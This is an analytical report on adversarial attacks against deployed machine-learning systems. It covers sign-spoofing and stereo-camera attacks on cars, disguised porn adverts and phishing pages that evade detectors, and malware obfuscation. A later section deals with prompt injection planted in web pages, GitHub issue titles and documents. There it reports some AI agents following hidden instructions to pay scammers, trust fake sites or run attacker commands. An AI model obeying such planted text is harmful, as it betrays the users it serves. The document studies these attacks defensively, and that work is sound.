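An attack that hides a sign from a car like that has to work every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working each time will succeed overall about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A faking attack with only a 10% chance of working each time will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so the true gap will differ.

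The one car without memory resisted all six attacks that the researchers tried on it, and the car that failed had memory, so memory doesn't fully explain why some cars resisted the attacks.

Going by the arithmetic, faking signs should be the more promising attack, and a later study with two of the same researchers supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that people would take for logos or graffiti but sign recognition models would take for traffic signs. In tests with two types of sign in various positions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. In a separate test on a whole driving system, it always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, while older methods never did.

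### Stripes that change distances

Some cars, drones and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which compares pictures from two lenses. Nearer objects shift more between the pictures. Repeated patterns make this shift hard to measure because one stripe looks much like the next. For example, if the lenses are half a metre apart and each has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 50 pixels. If the point lies on a pattern that repeats every 25 pixels, a shift of 75 pixels fits just as well, which would put the point 6.7 metres away.

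The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes a test on a real vehicle at a closed site. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be close enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. It also developed defences that recognise repeated patterns or change how a model responds to them. The announcement gives no success rates and does not identify the test vehicle as a model on sale.

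Repeating a pattern may not be enough to change the estimated distance. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated pattern confined to a patch had almost no effect. The patch was 7 metres away, and the estimate was 7.1 metres. The study then computed a more effective pattern. The Florida team reports that a small pattern can work if the attacker places it strategically, so the result probably depends on the pattern, its position and the software.

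Attackers who can reach a camera can also scratch its lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes doing this to one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera. The scratch produced a streak of light, and within it the camera reported a surface 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away. Anyone close enough to scratch a lens could paint over it instead, although a scratch looks more like ordinary wear.

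### Comparing models with products

| Test | Target | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Bare model, fully known | Wrong label for one photograph | 64% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Bare model, fully known | Intended wrong label for one video frame | 84.8% |
| Komkov and Petiushko | Bare model, fully known | Lower similarity to the wearer's own photograph | None given |
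| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Car on sale | Car enters the oncoming lane | None given |
| Wang and colleagues | Four cars on sale | Car misses a sign for a whole approach | 6.67% |
| Ma and colleagues | Two commercial sign recognition systems | System registers a false sign | 97% |
| University of Florida | Vehicle at a test site | Distance error large enough to trigger braking | None given |

The studies of sign-hiding attacks counted different things, so their results don't show that commercial cars are far more robust than research models. Wang and colleagues also tried the three hiding attacks on six research models, using only stop signs. The attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time when averaged over individual frames, but only 12.6% when the researchers allowed for memory and counted whole approaches.

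Two of the 12 combinations involving stop signs (about 17%) succeeded on the cars themselves. This is a tiny sample from two car models, but it doesn't suggest that the cars were harder to fool than the research models. Most of the apparent advantage of commercial cars comes from counting whole approaches and from including speed limit signs, which no attack hid.

An attack that makes a car misread its surroundings may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a full driving system, once tracking, planning and control were included.

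### From test sites to public roads

These researchers attacked their own models or vehicles under their control. Wang and colleagues also made sure nobody could see their altered signs from a public road.

In 2019, Tesla responded to Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in the lab's report. Tesla was in a good position to know about incidents involving its cars, but it also had a reason to reassure people. Its statement covers only one manufacturer up to 2019, and only incidents that the company had recognised as attacks.

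An attack could be hard to recognise. A car might brake for no visible reason and, by the time anyone investigated, the projector or the van with the odd picture on its back would be gone. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that repeated patterns, perhaps on a fence, can also cause errors without an attacker. To show that an attack had taken place, investigators would need the car's recorded images, the altered object or a good picture of it, a test that reproduced the error, and some evidence of intent.

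Evidence that somebody caused a collision or an intrusion with a deliberate perturbation would most likely be in crash investigations, recall notices and police reports. The experiments and Tesla's statement cannot show whether those records contain any.

### Why not just remove the sign?

A common-sense objection to the stop-sign attack is that a vandal could take the sign down or cover it with a bag, which requires no model or mathematics and works on human drivers as well as every make of car. The objection is stronger because most of the hiding attacks failed on commercial cars. Protesters have also disabled driverless cars without computing anything, by placing traffic cones on them.

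The usual reply is that people notice a missing sign and replace it, whereas a perturbation can stay in place. For this reason, Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to resemble graffiti. A human driver would still see a stop sign and have no reason to report it, while any vulnerable car would remain at risk. An attacker could also put copies of the same design at many junctions.

The harm these attacks could cause depends on whether one design works on many cars. In the commercial test, the two hiding attacks that succeeded affected only one of the four car models, so putting those stickers up around a city would mostly have no effect.

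The reply is stronger for false signs. Ma and colleagues argue that stickers on real signs tie an attacker to particular places, where routine inspections can find them. A picture that a car mistakes for a sign could go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, and theirs worked on two brands of car. An attacker could more simply print an ordinary speed limit sign and hold it up, but other drivers would see it too, and putting up a fake sign may be illegal. The computed picture is therefore most useful to someone who wants to affect only the machines, repeatedly and without attracting attention. Removing a real sign would be an easier and more reliable way to cause a single crash at one junction.

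## What the records of deployed detectors show

Companies that filter pictures, web pages and email constantly deal with attempts to fool their models, but they seldom publish their records. Two research groups have examined large numbers of these attempts. One collected disguised adverts from Chinese social media in 2018, and the other studied a month of a commercial phishing detector's logs from 2022. Both found evasive inputs made by real offenders, but none that clearly required a gradient to make. How much that absence proves depends on how each group chose its sample.

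### Disguised adverts on Chinese social media

China bans online pornography, and its social networks regularly delete it. Advertisers who use sexual pictures to sell apps, videos or gambling therefore want to hide the content from automatic filters while keeping it visible to customers. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched about 4.04 million images for such adverts. Of these, 3.8 million came from the 63 busiest forums on Baidu Tieba, a large discussion site, and the rest came from comments under popular accounts on Weibo, a microblogging service.

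Their detection tool, Malèna, first discarded every picture without text or a QR code, because an advert has to tell customers where to go. It then located each person in the remaining pictures and classified a separate crop of each one. The advertisers could not disguise everything without losing their customers' interest, so at least one crop was likely to be fairly clear even when a filter misclassified the whole picture. Finally, the tool ran the suspicious pictures through four existing pornography detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one of them had missed.

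This left 4,353 pictures, or about one in every 930. Most of the alterations were easy to see.

| Alteration | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the body | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours, including greyscale | 160 | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture, such as brickwork | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency | 46 | 1.0% |

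Some advertisers combined these methods, and 816 pictures had at least three of them. Noise and blur make edges harder for a model to find, while greyscale removes skin colour, which the detectors probably relied on. Yuan and colleagues tested five of the alterations on Google's and Yahoo's detectors, using 250 ordinary pornographic pictures. Turning a picture by 45 degrees hid it from the detectors better than turning it by 90, and light noise worked about as well as heavy noise. An advertiser could learn this by uploading pictures and seeing which stayed up.

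Some of the advertising was clearly coordinated. The researchers linked pictures that shared contact details or the same explicit image, and found 19 groups of more than ten pictures. In the largest group, 1,314 accounts posted 1,325 pictures under 1,515 Tieba threads between April and July 2018. All but 87 of the pictures were variants of a single image, and their QR codes led to at least seven sex apps. This method could count rival advertisers as one group, because some apparently took other people's adverts and replaced the contact details. But the pictures in the largest group were screenshots from one of the advertised apps, which makes a single organiser more likely.

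### What the 35.6% measures

All four detectors missed the same 35.6% of the pictures. That isn't the advertisers' success rate, because Malèna includes only pictures that fooled at least one detector and so leaves out every disguised advert that all four caught. If there were another 4,353 of those, the number missed by all four would still be about 1,550, but the rate would be 17.8%.

The total also leaves out anything that Tieba and Weibo blocked at upload or deleted before the researchers' software could collect it. The four detectors were only stand-ins for the sites' own defences, which the adverts had already got past. Those defences may or may not have included Baidu's commercial detector.

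In a test on 250 disguised adverts and 250 other pictures, Malèna flagged 233 pictures, of which 212 were adverts. Its flags were correct 91% of the time (its precision), and it found 85% of the adverts (its recall). It therefore probably missed some adverts in the main search, especially those whose text it could not find.

The 91% figure does not apply to the main search. In the test, the tool wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images, or 8.4%. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms among 4 million images, yet the researchers report only 4,353 finds. Either the test images were unusually difficult or somebody removed the false alarms afterwards.

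Yuan and colleagues traced the adverts to 3,080 accounts on Tieba and 472 on Weibo. When they checked on August 30, Tieba had banned or deleted 2,748 of its accounts, while 399 of the Weibo accounts were still active. Weibo had much less time to act, because the researchers had stopped collecting from Tieba in mid-July but from Weibo only five days before the check. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Weibo was more careless.

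The study contains little information about harm. Its detailed analysis identifies 377 accounts as hijacked from legitimate users, although its introduction gives a total of 1,676. Losing an account is a harm, but stealing one doesn't require fooling an image model. The study gives no figures for how many people saw the adverts, installed the apps or lost money. Some adverts offered child sexual abuse material, so the harm behind them may have been grave, though nobody measured it.

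The researchers also ran a smaller search on Twitter and found six such adverts among 80,000 pictures, compared with the roughly 86 expected at the Chinese rate. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise what they post.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

For the second study, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a leading security company whether its analysts ever came across adversarial examples. The company's phishing detector uses several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare a page's appearance with that of genuine pages and detect login forms. Together they score how likely the page is to be phishing. The system blocks or allows pages with clear scores and sends the rest to a human analyst.

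In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues focused on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most, and found 9,174 pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after viewing about 4,600.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
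| Altered style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Blurring, stretching and cropping all interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Other methods were even cruder. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name, and one asked for a "Passwrd".

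Apruzzese and colleagues could not be certain, but they concluded that the phishers probably had not computed gradients to make these pages, since easier methods worked.

The other 4,500 or so pages, about 98% of those the detector could not classify confidently, apparently involved no attempt at evasion. The uncertain results had other causes, such as a company's new logo or a background that keeps changing, as on Netflix.

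If the pages the researchers didn't inspect were like the ones they did, the month's doubtful cases included about 200 evasive pages. This is a tiny share of everything the detector examined, but it doesn't show how often phishers fooled the detector, because any page it confidently judged harmless would never have entered the sample. The 100 pages also hadn't necessarily got through, because an analyst still had to decide on each one.

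### Whether either search could have found a computed attack

The missing pages matter most for the narrow question, because a computed attack that works well makes the model confidently wrong, as the panda picture and Skylight Cyber's additions to malware did. A phishing page with an equally successful perturbation would have passed the company's detector without an analyst seeing it. The logs of doubtful cases therefore probably contain clumsy and failed attacks, but not the most successful ones. Looking at screenshots is also a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible.

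The image study is stronger on this point because its researchers looked for computed perturbations directly. They searched all their finds for a picture that looked almost untouched but got past all four detectors, and there were none. To check that their tool, Malèna, could have found one, they used an established gradient method to compute 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model, which has public parameters. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, while Malèna detected 196.

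That is good evidence against one kind of computed attack, a faint perturbation that beats all four detectors, but the search could have missed others. It covered only pictures that beat all four, and a perturbation computed on Yahoo's model might well fail against Google's. The researchers also assumed that a computed change would be faint. Almost half the adverts had visible noise, and nobody can tell from a picture alone whether all of that noise was random. But the researchers' tests showed that random noise was enough, so the advertisers had little to gain from computing it.

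Ji, Lee and colleagues later raised the possibility that some phishers do something subtler. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), they ran 451,514 real phishing pages through research detectors that compare logos or whole screenshots with those of well-known brands. They then inspected 6,000 of the missed pages, 1,000 for each of six detectors. Many had visibly altered logos, but in others the logo looked right and the detector had located it correctly, yet scored it as too different from the real one. For one detector, Phishpedia, 190 of 206 such logos had a similarity score between 0.6 and the detector's threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that this "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation."

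The scores are weak evidence of that. The researchers had selected pages that the detectors missed, so the logos had to score below the threshold, and logos that look right would probably score fairly close to it. For another detector, PhishZoo, the suspicious range ran from 0 to the threshold of 40, which covers any score a missed page could have. Ordinary differences in size, image quality or design could explain such results. The most common visible fault among the pages Phishpedia missed was an outdated logo, in 19.4% of cases, and phishers may use old logos only because they are copying old pages.

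The same study also suggests that a phisher might not need to compute perturbations. Ji and colleagues altered logos on copies of genuine pages and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia detected 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos. Computed perturbations lowered this only to 58.8%, while blurring the logo lowered it to 32.2%, changing its colours to 17.9% and removing it to 11.4%. A computed attack aimed more precisely at Phishpedia might have done better, but a phisher could avoid most of these detections with an image editor.

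### How well evasive pages fool people

To make money, a phishing page has to fool the detector and also persuade a visitor to type in a password. A blurred or missing logo may make the page less convincing. Neither the logs nor Ji and colleagues' collection shows how many people fell for the pages, but one experiment gives an indication.

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested how well people recognise phishing pages, using 28 of the 100 evasive pages whose screenshots Apruzzese and colleagues had published. Half of the 470 participants, all in the United States, judged a mixture of legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged a mixture of legitimate pages and evasive ones. Participants recognised the ordinary phishing pages 51% of the time and the evasive pages, which real phishers had made, 63% of the time.

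The ordinary pages fooled 49% of viewers and the evasive pages fooled 37%, so a phisher who used an evasive page would have to reach about a third more people to deceive the same number. The evasive page would still be well worth using if it got past a filter that would have blocked the ordinary one.

Evasion doesn't always make phishing pages easier for people to recognise. The researchers also made their own phishing pages, which got past a detector they had trained. Participants recognised 85% of those with added spelling mistakes, but only 50% to 56% of those with extra images at the bottom, a new background or a visible password, about the same as for ordinary phishing pages.

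These figures come from an artificial setting. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, saw only screenshots and risked nothing. The 28 pages imitated eight brands and the ordinary ones imitated 15, so the brands may explain part of the difference. Yuan, Hao and colleagues also say the company's detector had over 9,000 "false negatives" (phishing pages it missed) in a month, but the original study describes these as uncertain cases that went to analysts. The experiment shows that real evasive pages can deceive people, but not that these pages reached any victims.

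### Newer image filters and the same old tricks

The detectors in the image study date from 2018, and companies have since built image filters on much larger models. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services, from Google, Amazon and OpenAI, on 1,000 pornographic pictures. They made a simple alteration to the pictures each service had flagged and measured how many that service then accepted.

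Converting the pictures to greyscale now changes only 1.1% to 4.2% of decisions. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, changed 6.3% of Google's decisions, 8.1% of OpenAI's and 44.0% of Amazon's. Scattering black and white dots over the pictures changed 45.5% of Amazon's decisions, even when the researchers limited how different the result could look.

None of this required a gradient, a substitute model or any knowledge of the services. But it is a laboratory test, so it doesn't measure how often people upload negatives to get past a filter. The rates also can't be used to tell whether filters have improved since 2018, because Alecci and colleagues started with pictures that each service had caught, while the earlier researchers kept only pictures that at least one detector had missed.

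### Hidden text in spam

An attacker can alter an email without the recipient noticing. Most marketing emails are small web pages, and their styling code can shrink text to nothing or make it transparent. Spammers use this to add irrelevant words that the spam filter processes but the recipient doesn't see. In January 2025, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, reported an increase in this practice.

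Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes cases from March 2024 to July 2025. One phishing email imitated the American retailer Harbor Freight. Its visible text was in English, but French words hidden in its code misled Microsoft's language detection. This can help a spammer if a filter applies different rules to different languages. Another sender put invisible characters between the letters of "Norton LifeLock", a security brand, so that software searching for the name would not find it.

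These inputs are evasive, but nothing in the examples suggests that anyone computed them. In most cases the sender seems to have guessed what the filter looks for. Cisco Talos gives no figures for how often hidden text got a message delivered or what the recipients lost.

The group compared spam with legitimate email and reports that hidden content was far more common in spam. But it used only emails that Cisco's customers had reclassified because they disagreed with the filter's decision. This sample contains a disproportionate number of the filter's mistakes, so it is weak evidence about email in general. Hidden content also has innocent uses, such as layouts that change to fit a phone, and Cisco Talos' *CSS abuse for evasion and tracking* describes senders using the same styling code to track what recipients do. The presence of hidden content therefore doesn't prove that the sender was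 trying to fool a model.

Cisco, which sells email security, also tested how hidden text could affect language models. Its researchers added a little invisible text to a real phishing email, and this changed GPT-4o mini's classification of the sender's intent from "neutral" to "positive". The added text was meant to make the message look harmless and contained no instructions to the model.

### Players who test a chat filter

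Roblox, an online game platform popular with children, replaces forbidden words in its chat with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues recorded 336 hours of chat in four games during 2024 and 2025, collecting about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

To study evasion, they read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had already caught. These users split forbidden phrases over several lines, replaced letters with numbers, used code words and tried different spellings to see which would get through. Trying different spellings is a simple black-box attack, carried out by a person instead of an algorithm. The filter makes this easier by showing users at once whether an attempt has failed, which is the kind of feedback Facebook tries to keep from spammers.

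The sample of 94 users can show which tactics people use, but not how common evasion is or how often it succeeds. Kaushik and colleagues chose users the filter had caught, which excluded anyone who had evaded it from the start. They also found messages involving grooming, sexual content and bullying that the filter had let through. Many of these needed no disguise, because the danger was clear only from a whole conversation and the filter mostly checked one message at a time. The study did not follow what happened to the children who received these messages.

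Similar spellings appear wherever a site checks words. *Monet* (2026) examined image generators that people had adapted for harmful purposes and shared online, and found 66 with disguised words in their names, such as "CR1M3". But a filter that only checks names against a list of forbidden words isn't a machine learning model, so a name that gets past it is not an adversarial example even in the broad sense.

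### Disguised malware in a software library

The most direct comparison between computed attacks and real ones comes from PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software packages. Criminals upload malicious packages there, hoping somebody will install them. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues trained a model to detect these packages and then attacked it. Their program rewrote malicious code without changing its behaviour, for example by encoding web addresses or adding useless lines, and used the model's scores to choose the most effective changes. This cut the detection rate from 95% to 24%.

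The researchers then ran two versions of their detector, one trained on such disguises, on all 122,398 releases uploaded to PyPI during 80 days in late 2024. Between them, the two versions found 254 malicious packages. Only 66 of these, or 26%, used any of the disguises from the laboratory, and 31 of those used more than one.

Montaruli and colleagues conclude that real attackers make only limited use of these techniques. Their sample has the same weakness as the phishing logs, because it includes only the 254 packages that the detectors caught. Other databases brought the number of known malicious uploads in the period to 354, so both versions had missed about 100. The overall share of disguised packages would be 19% if none of those were disguised and 47% if all of them were. Undiscovered malicious packages could change the figure further.

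Even a disguised package may not be an attempt to fool a machine learning model. Encoding a web address also hides it from human analysts and simple search rules, and criminals did this long before such models existed. PyPI tried automatic malware scanning in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. People who uploaded malware in 2024 therefore had less reason to compute changes that would evade a detector than the laboratory results alone would suggest.

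## Hidden instructions aimed at language models

Spammers add invisible words to an email to change how a filter classifies it. When the filter is a language model, they can also hide instructions telling it to let the email through. Hidden instructions like this require no computation and no access to the model's parameters. Researchers have found them on thousands of web pages, and in 2026 attackers used instructions planted for a model to empty a cryptocurrency wallet and, most likely, to hijack a coding tool.

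### Commands and data in one text

When someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a hotel's web page, the assistant's software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page into one text, which a language model continues with a reply. Suppose the hotel has hidden an instruction on the page, in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to call it the best hotel in the city. The model receives that instruction in the same form as the developer's. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends and train the model to ignore commands between those marks, but the training only makes the model less likely to follow them.

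Other software avoids the problem by keeping commands and data apart. A well-designed booking system passes a guest's name to its database separately from the command to store it, so if a guest types a command as their name, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, attribute the problem to the lack of a reliable boundary between commands and data in programs built on language models.

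People who plant instructions in web pages hide them from human readers with the same styling tricks that spammers use, or put them in comments in the page's code. About half the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display.

The possible damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. Sewani (2026) writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that a browser assistant which can only summarise pages is low-risk. An agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, is a much more valuable target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

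### Whether it counts as an adversarial example

Hidden instructions easily fit the broad definition, and some serve the same purpose as an altered picture. In December 2025, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page advertising "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI advert reviewer approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes the hiding methods, which included invisible type, lookalike letters from other alphabets and text that appeared only after a delay. An advert reviewer is a classifier with two labels, "approve" and "reject", and the page's author was trying to change "reject" to "approve". The advertisers on Baidu Tieba had the same aim when they added noise to their pictures.

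Hidden instructions are arguably a separate kind of attack because they cause a different kind of error. A classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon has misidentified the picture, whereas a language model that follows a planted instruction may have interpreted every word correctly but misjudged who was entitled to give it. The same instruction would be harmless if the user had typed it.

The remedies differ too. Developers can defend against hidden instructions by limiting what the model can do, as well as by training it. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool of the same name, drew this lesson after an attack on its software. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares letting a language model run commands while it reads strangers' messages to letting every user of the site run commands themselves. NIST's taxonomy also lists the two attacks separately, with evasion under predictive AI and indirect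 prompt injection under generative AI.

The second argument describes the mechanism better, but the harm to victims is the same under either label. The known incidents show no sign of computed text, so none of them count as adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

### Two searches of the web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, an account of its search for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

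| | Google | Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Several monthly snapshots | 1.2 billion addresses from one snapshot, plus targeted searches |
| First filter | Popular phrases | 3,963 phrases |
| Checking | Gemini, then people | Grouping by rules and manual review |
| Result | Categories and a growth rate | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages |

The 1.2 billion addresses yielded 12,075 hidden instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The total of 15,387 also includes 3,312 from the targeted searches, so it does not measure how common hidden instructions are.

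Both groups had to distinguish planted instructions from writing about them. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their 31,206 initial matches, which included tutorials, code samples and news articles. A genuine instruction to a model can also be innocent. For example, Unit 42's article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands the article quotes.

Searching for known phrases also misses a lot. Khodayari and colleagues say they may have missed disguised wording, languages other than English and instructions inside images. A site can also show its hidden text only to AI visitors, so that the archive's crawler receives a clean page. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and neither search covered private email. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum.

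The scans found no computed attacks, but they were poorly suited to finding them. A computed string that steers a language model can look like gibberish, so it would probably not contain any of the phrases on either list.

Google's most quoted result is a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Each snapshot also covers a somewhat different set of pages, and Google does not report adjusting for that. The figure suggests growing interest, but it does not measure how large the threat was at either date.

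### What the planters wanted

Google found harmless pranks, such as a request that an assistant tweet like a bird. Other site owners asked AI tools to include useful context in their summaries, promoted their own businesses, or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading.

The malicious cases involved stealing data or destroying files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes instructions to collect passwords and send them to an email address. Google judged that most of the people writing such instructions were experimenting or playing pranks, and saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

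Khodayari and colleagues' counts point the same way. An instruction could have more than one purpose, so these overlap:

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
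| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Website operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions from Common Crawl on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. Most of the instructions were therefore written by operators for AI systems that visited their own pages, especially programs that collect text in bulk, and involved no break-in.

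Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to a program copying the site could reasonably call that defence. Large companies use hidden instructions too. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company used the prompts to counter abuse, but someone trying to steal data might ask an agent for much the same information.

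### How often models comply

To find out whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and people checked all the results. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

The page format made a large difference to compliance. When models received pages as plain text, small models complied 8.0% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. Plain text removes the code that reveals a sentence as invisible, so the sentence looks like any other on the page. When models received the server's complete response, including that code, compliance fell to 0.2%. Some of that drop came from errors, which ended 25.8% of those trials, typically when the page was too long for the model.

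In 800 trials, the two closed commercial models followed the planted instruction five times and pointed it out about a quarter of the time. In six trials across all the models, a model pointed out the instruction but still followed it.

An attacker can succeed much more often than these averages. Almost all the instructions Khodayari and colleagues collected told the model to drop its task and do something else, and many of the people who wrote them were joking or making a point. A serious attacker can write text to suit one system and test it in private. The security researcher Adnan Khan did this with a copy of Cline's code repository. His text resembled a routine technical message, and he reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every test.

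The summarising task also couldn't show whether a model would do something harmful. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Zscaler, another security company, tested this with an agent that could make payments. Zscaler had found a web page posing as software documentation. The page contained hidden instructions for AI agents to fix an error by buying a worthless $3 licence key, with the payment going to the scammers' cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler ran its agent on 26 models, and four of them paid.

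### Shared wording and the question of coordination

Many of the instructions on the web are nearly identical. Khodayari and colleagues grouped theirs into 363 templates, and the 54 most common accounted for 95% of the total. Some of the largest groups were:

| What the template tells a model to do | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| Tell a story on a given subject | 1,463 | 2 |
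| Send the user to a particular site | 1,262 | 1 |
| Return the same string indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| Write an editorial on a given subject | 998 | 12 |
| Treat the page as the only authority on its subject | 541 | 1 |

The instruction to repeat a string indefinitely appeared on 1,018 hosts. This is more notable than a template appearing a thousand times on one host, which shows only that its owner put the same text on many pages. A header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017 hosts, so the two figures probably describe the same servers. A single operator or hosting company may have configured them all the same way, or many people may have copied the same line. Either way, the likely result was a useless answer from someone's AI program, not a theft.

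The security company Forcepoint published Sewani's ten examples from live websites on April 22, 2026. He argues that shared templates "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation." But people often copy jokes and tricks from one another, and several of his examples look like copies of this kind. One hidden text asks for a poem about corn, another asks for repeated use of the word "cows", and a third appears under the label "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as cover in case somebody reviews the code.

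His first example asks AI assistants for a secret key but also tells them not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the string that contestants have to find. The page could easily be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people from solving it with AI.

Sewani and Unit 42 both list a page with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding the two companies' findings together would count at least one attack twice. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the attacker intended, because it has little information about which attacks worked. It describes the technique as "actively weaponized", but knows of no confirmed success against an advert reviewer like the one the glasses scam targeted.

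Khodayari and colleagues state that their data do not show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares Google's and Forcepoint's work, reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Zscaler's two cases come closer. In both, the attackers hid instructions in web pages and manipulated search rankings so that AI agents would be more likely to find those pages. In the second case, they copied the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and added text telling agents to rank the fake site first. When Zscaler showed models only the fake site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it as genuine, but no model did so when it could also see the real one.

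These were planned operations with an obvious financial motive, but Mascellino reports no real victims. Victims might not come forward, because someone whose agent spends $3 on a software key may never notice. But payments to a cryptocurrency wallet are usually public, so investigators should often be able to check whether a scam like this made money.

Criminals can also rent the tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that discussion on closed criminal forums has moved from theory to products for sale. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools hide commands in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month. An advert on a criminal forum shows that the seller expects customers, but not that the product works or that anyone has used it. Customers who rent the same tool may also be otherwise unconnected.

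### The hijacked coding tool

The best-documented incident began on December 21, 2025, when Cline set up an AI system to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system gave the title of each report to Claude, which could run commands on the machine doing the sorting, so anyone with a GitHub account could put an instruction in a title and have Claude carry it out.

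That machine had no authority to release software. But it shared temporary files with the process that published Cline's nightly test versions, and an attacker could use those files to reach the credentials for publishing official ones. Khan found the flaw and reported it on January 1, 2026. After several attempts he had received no useful reply, so he published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the AI system within 30 minutes.

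Cline then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for.

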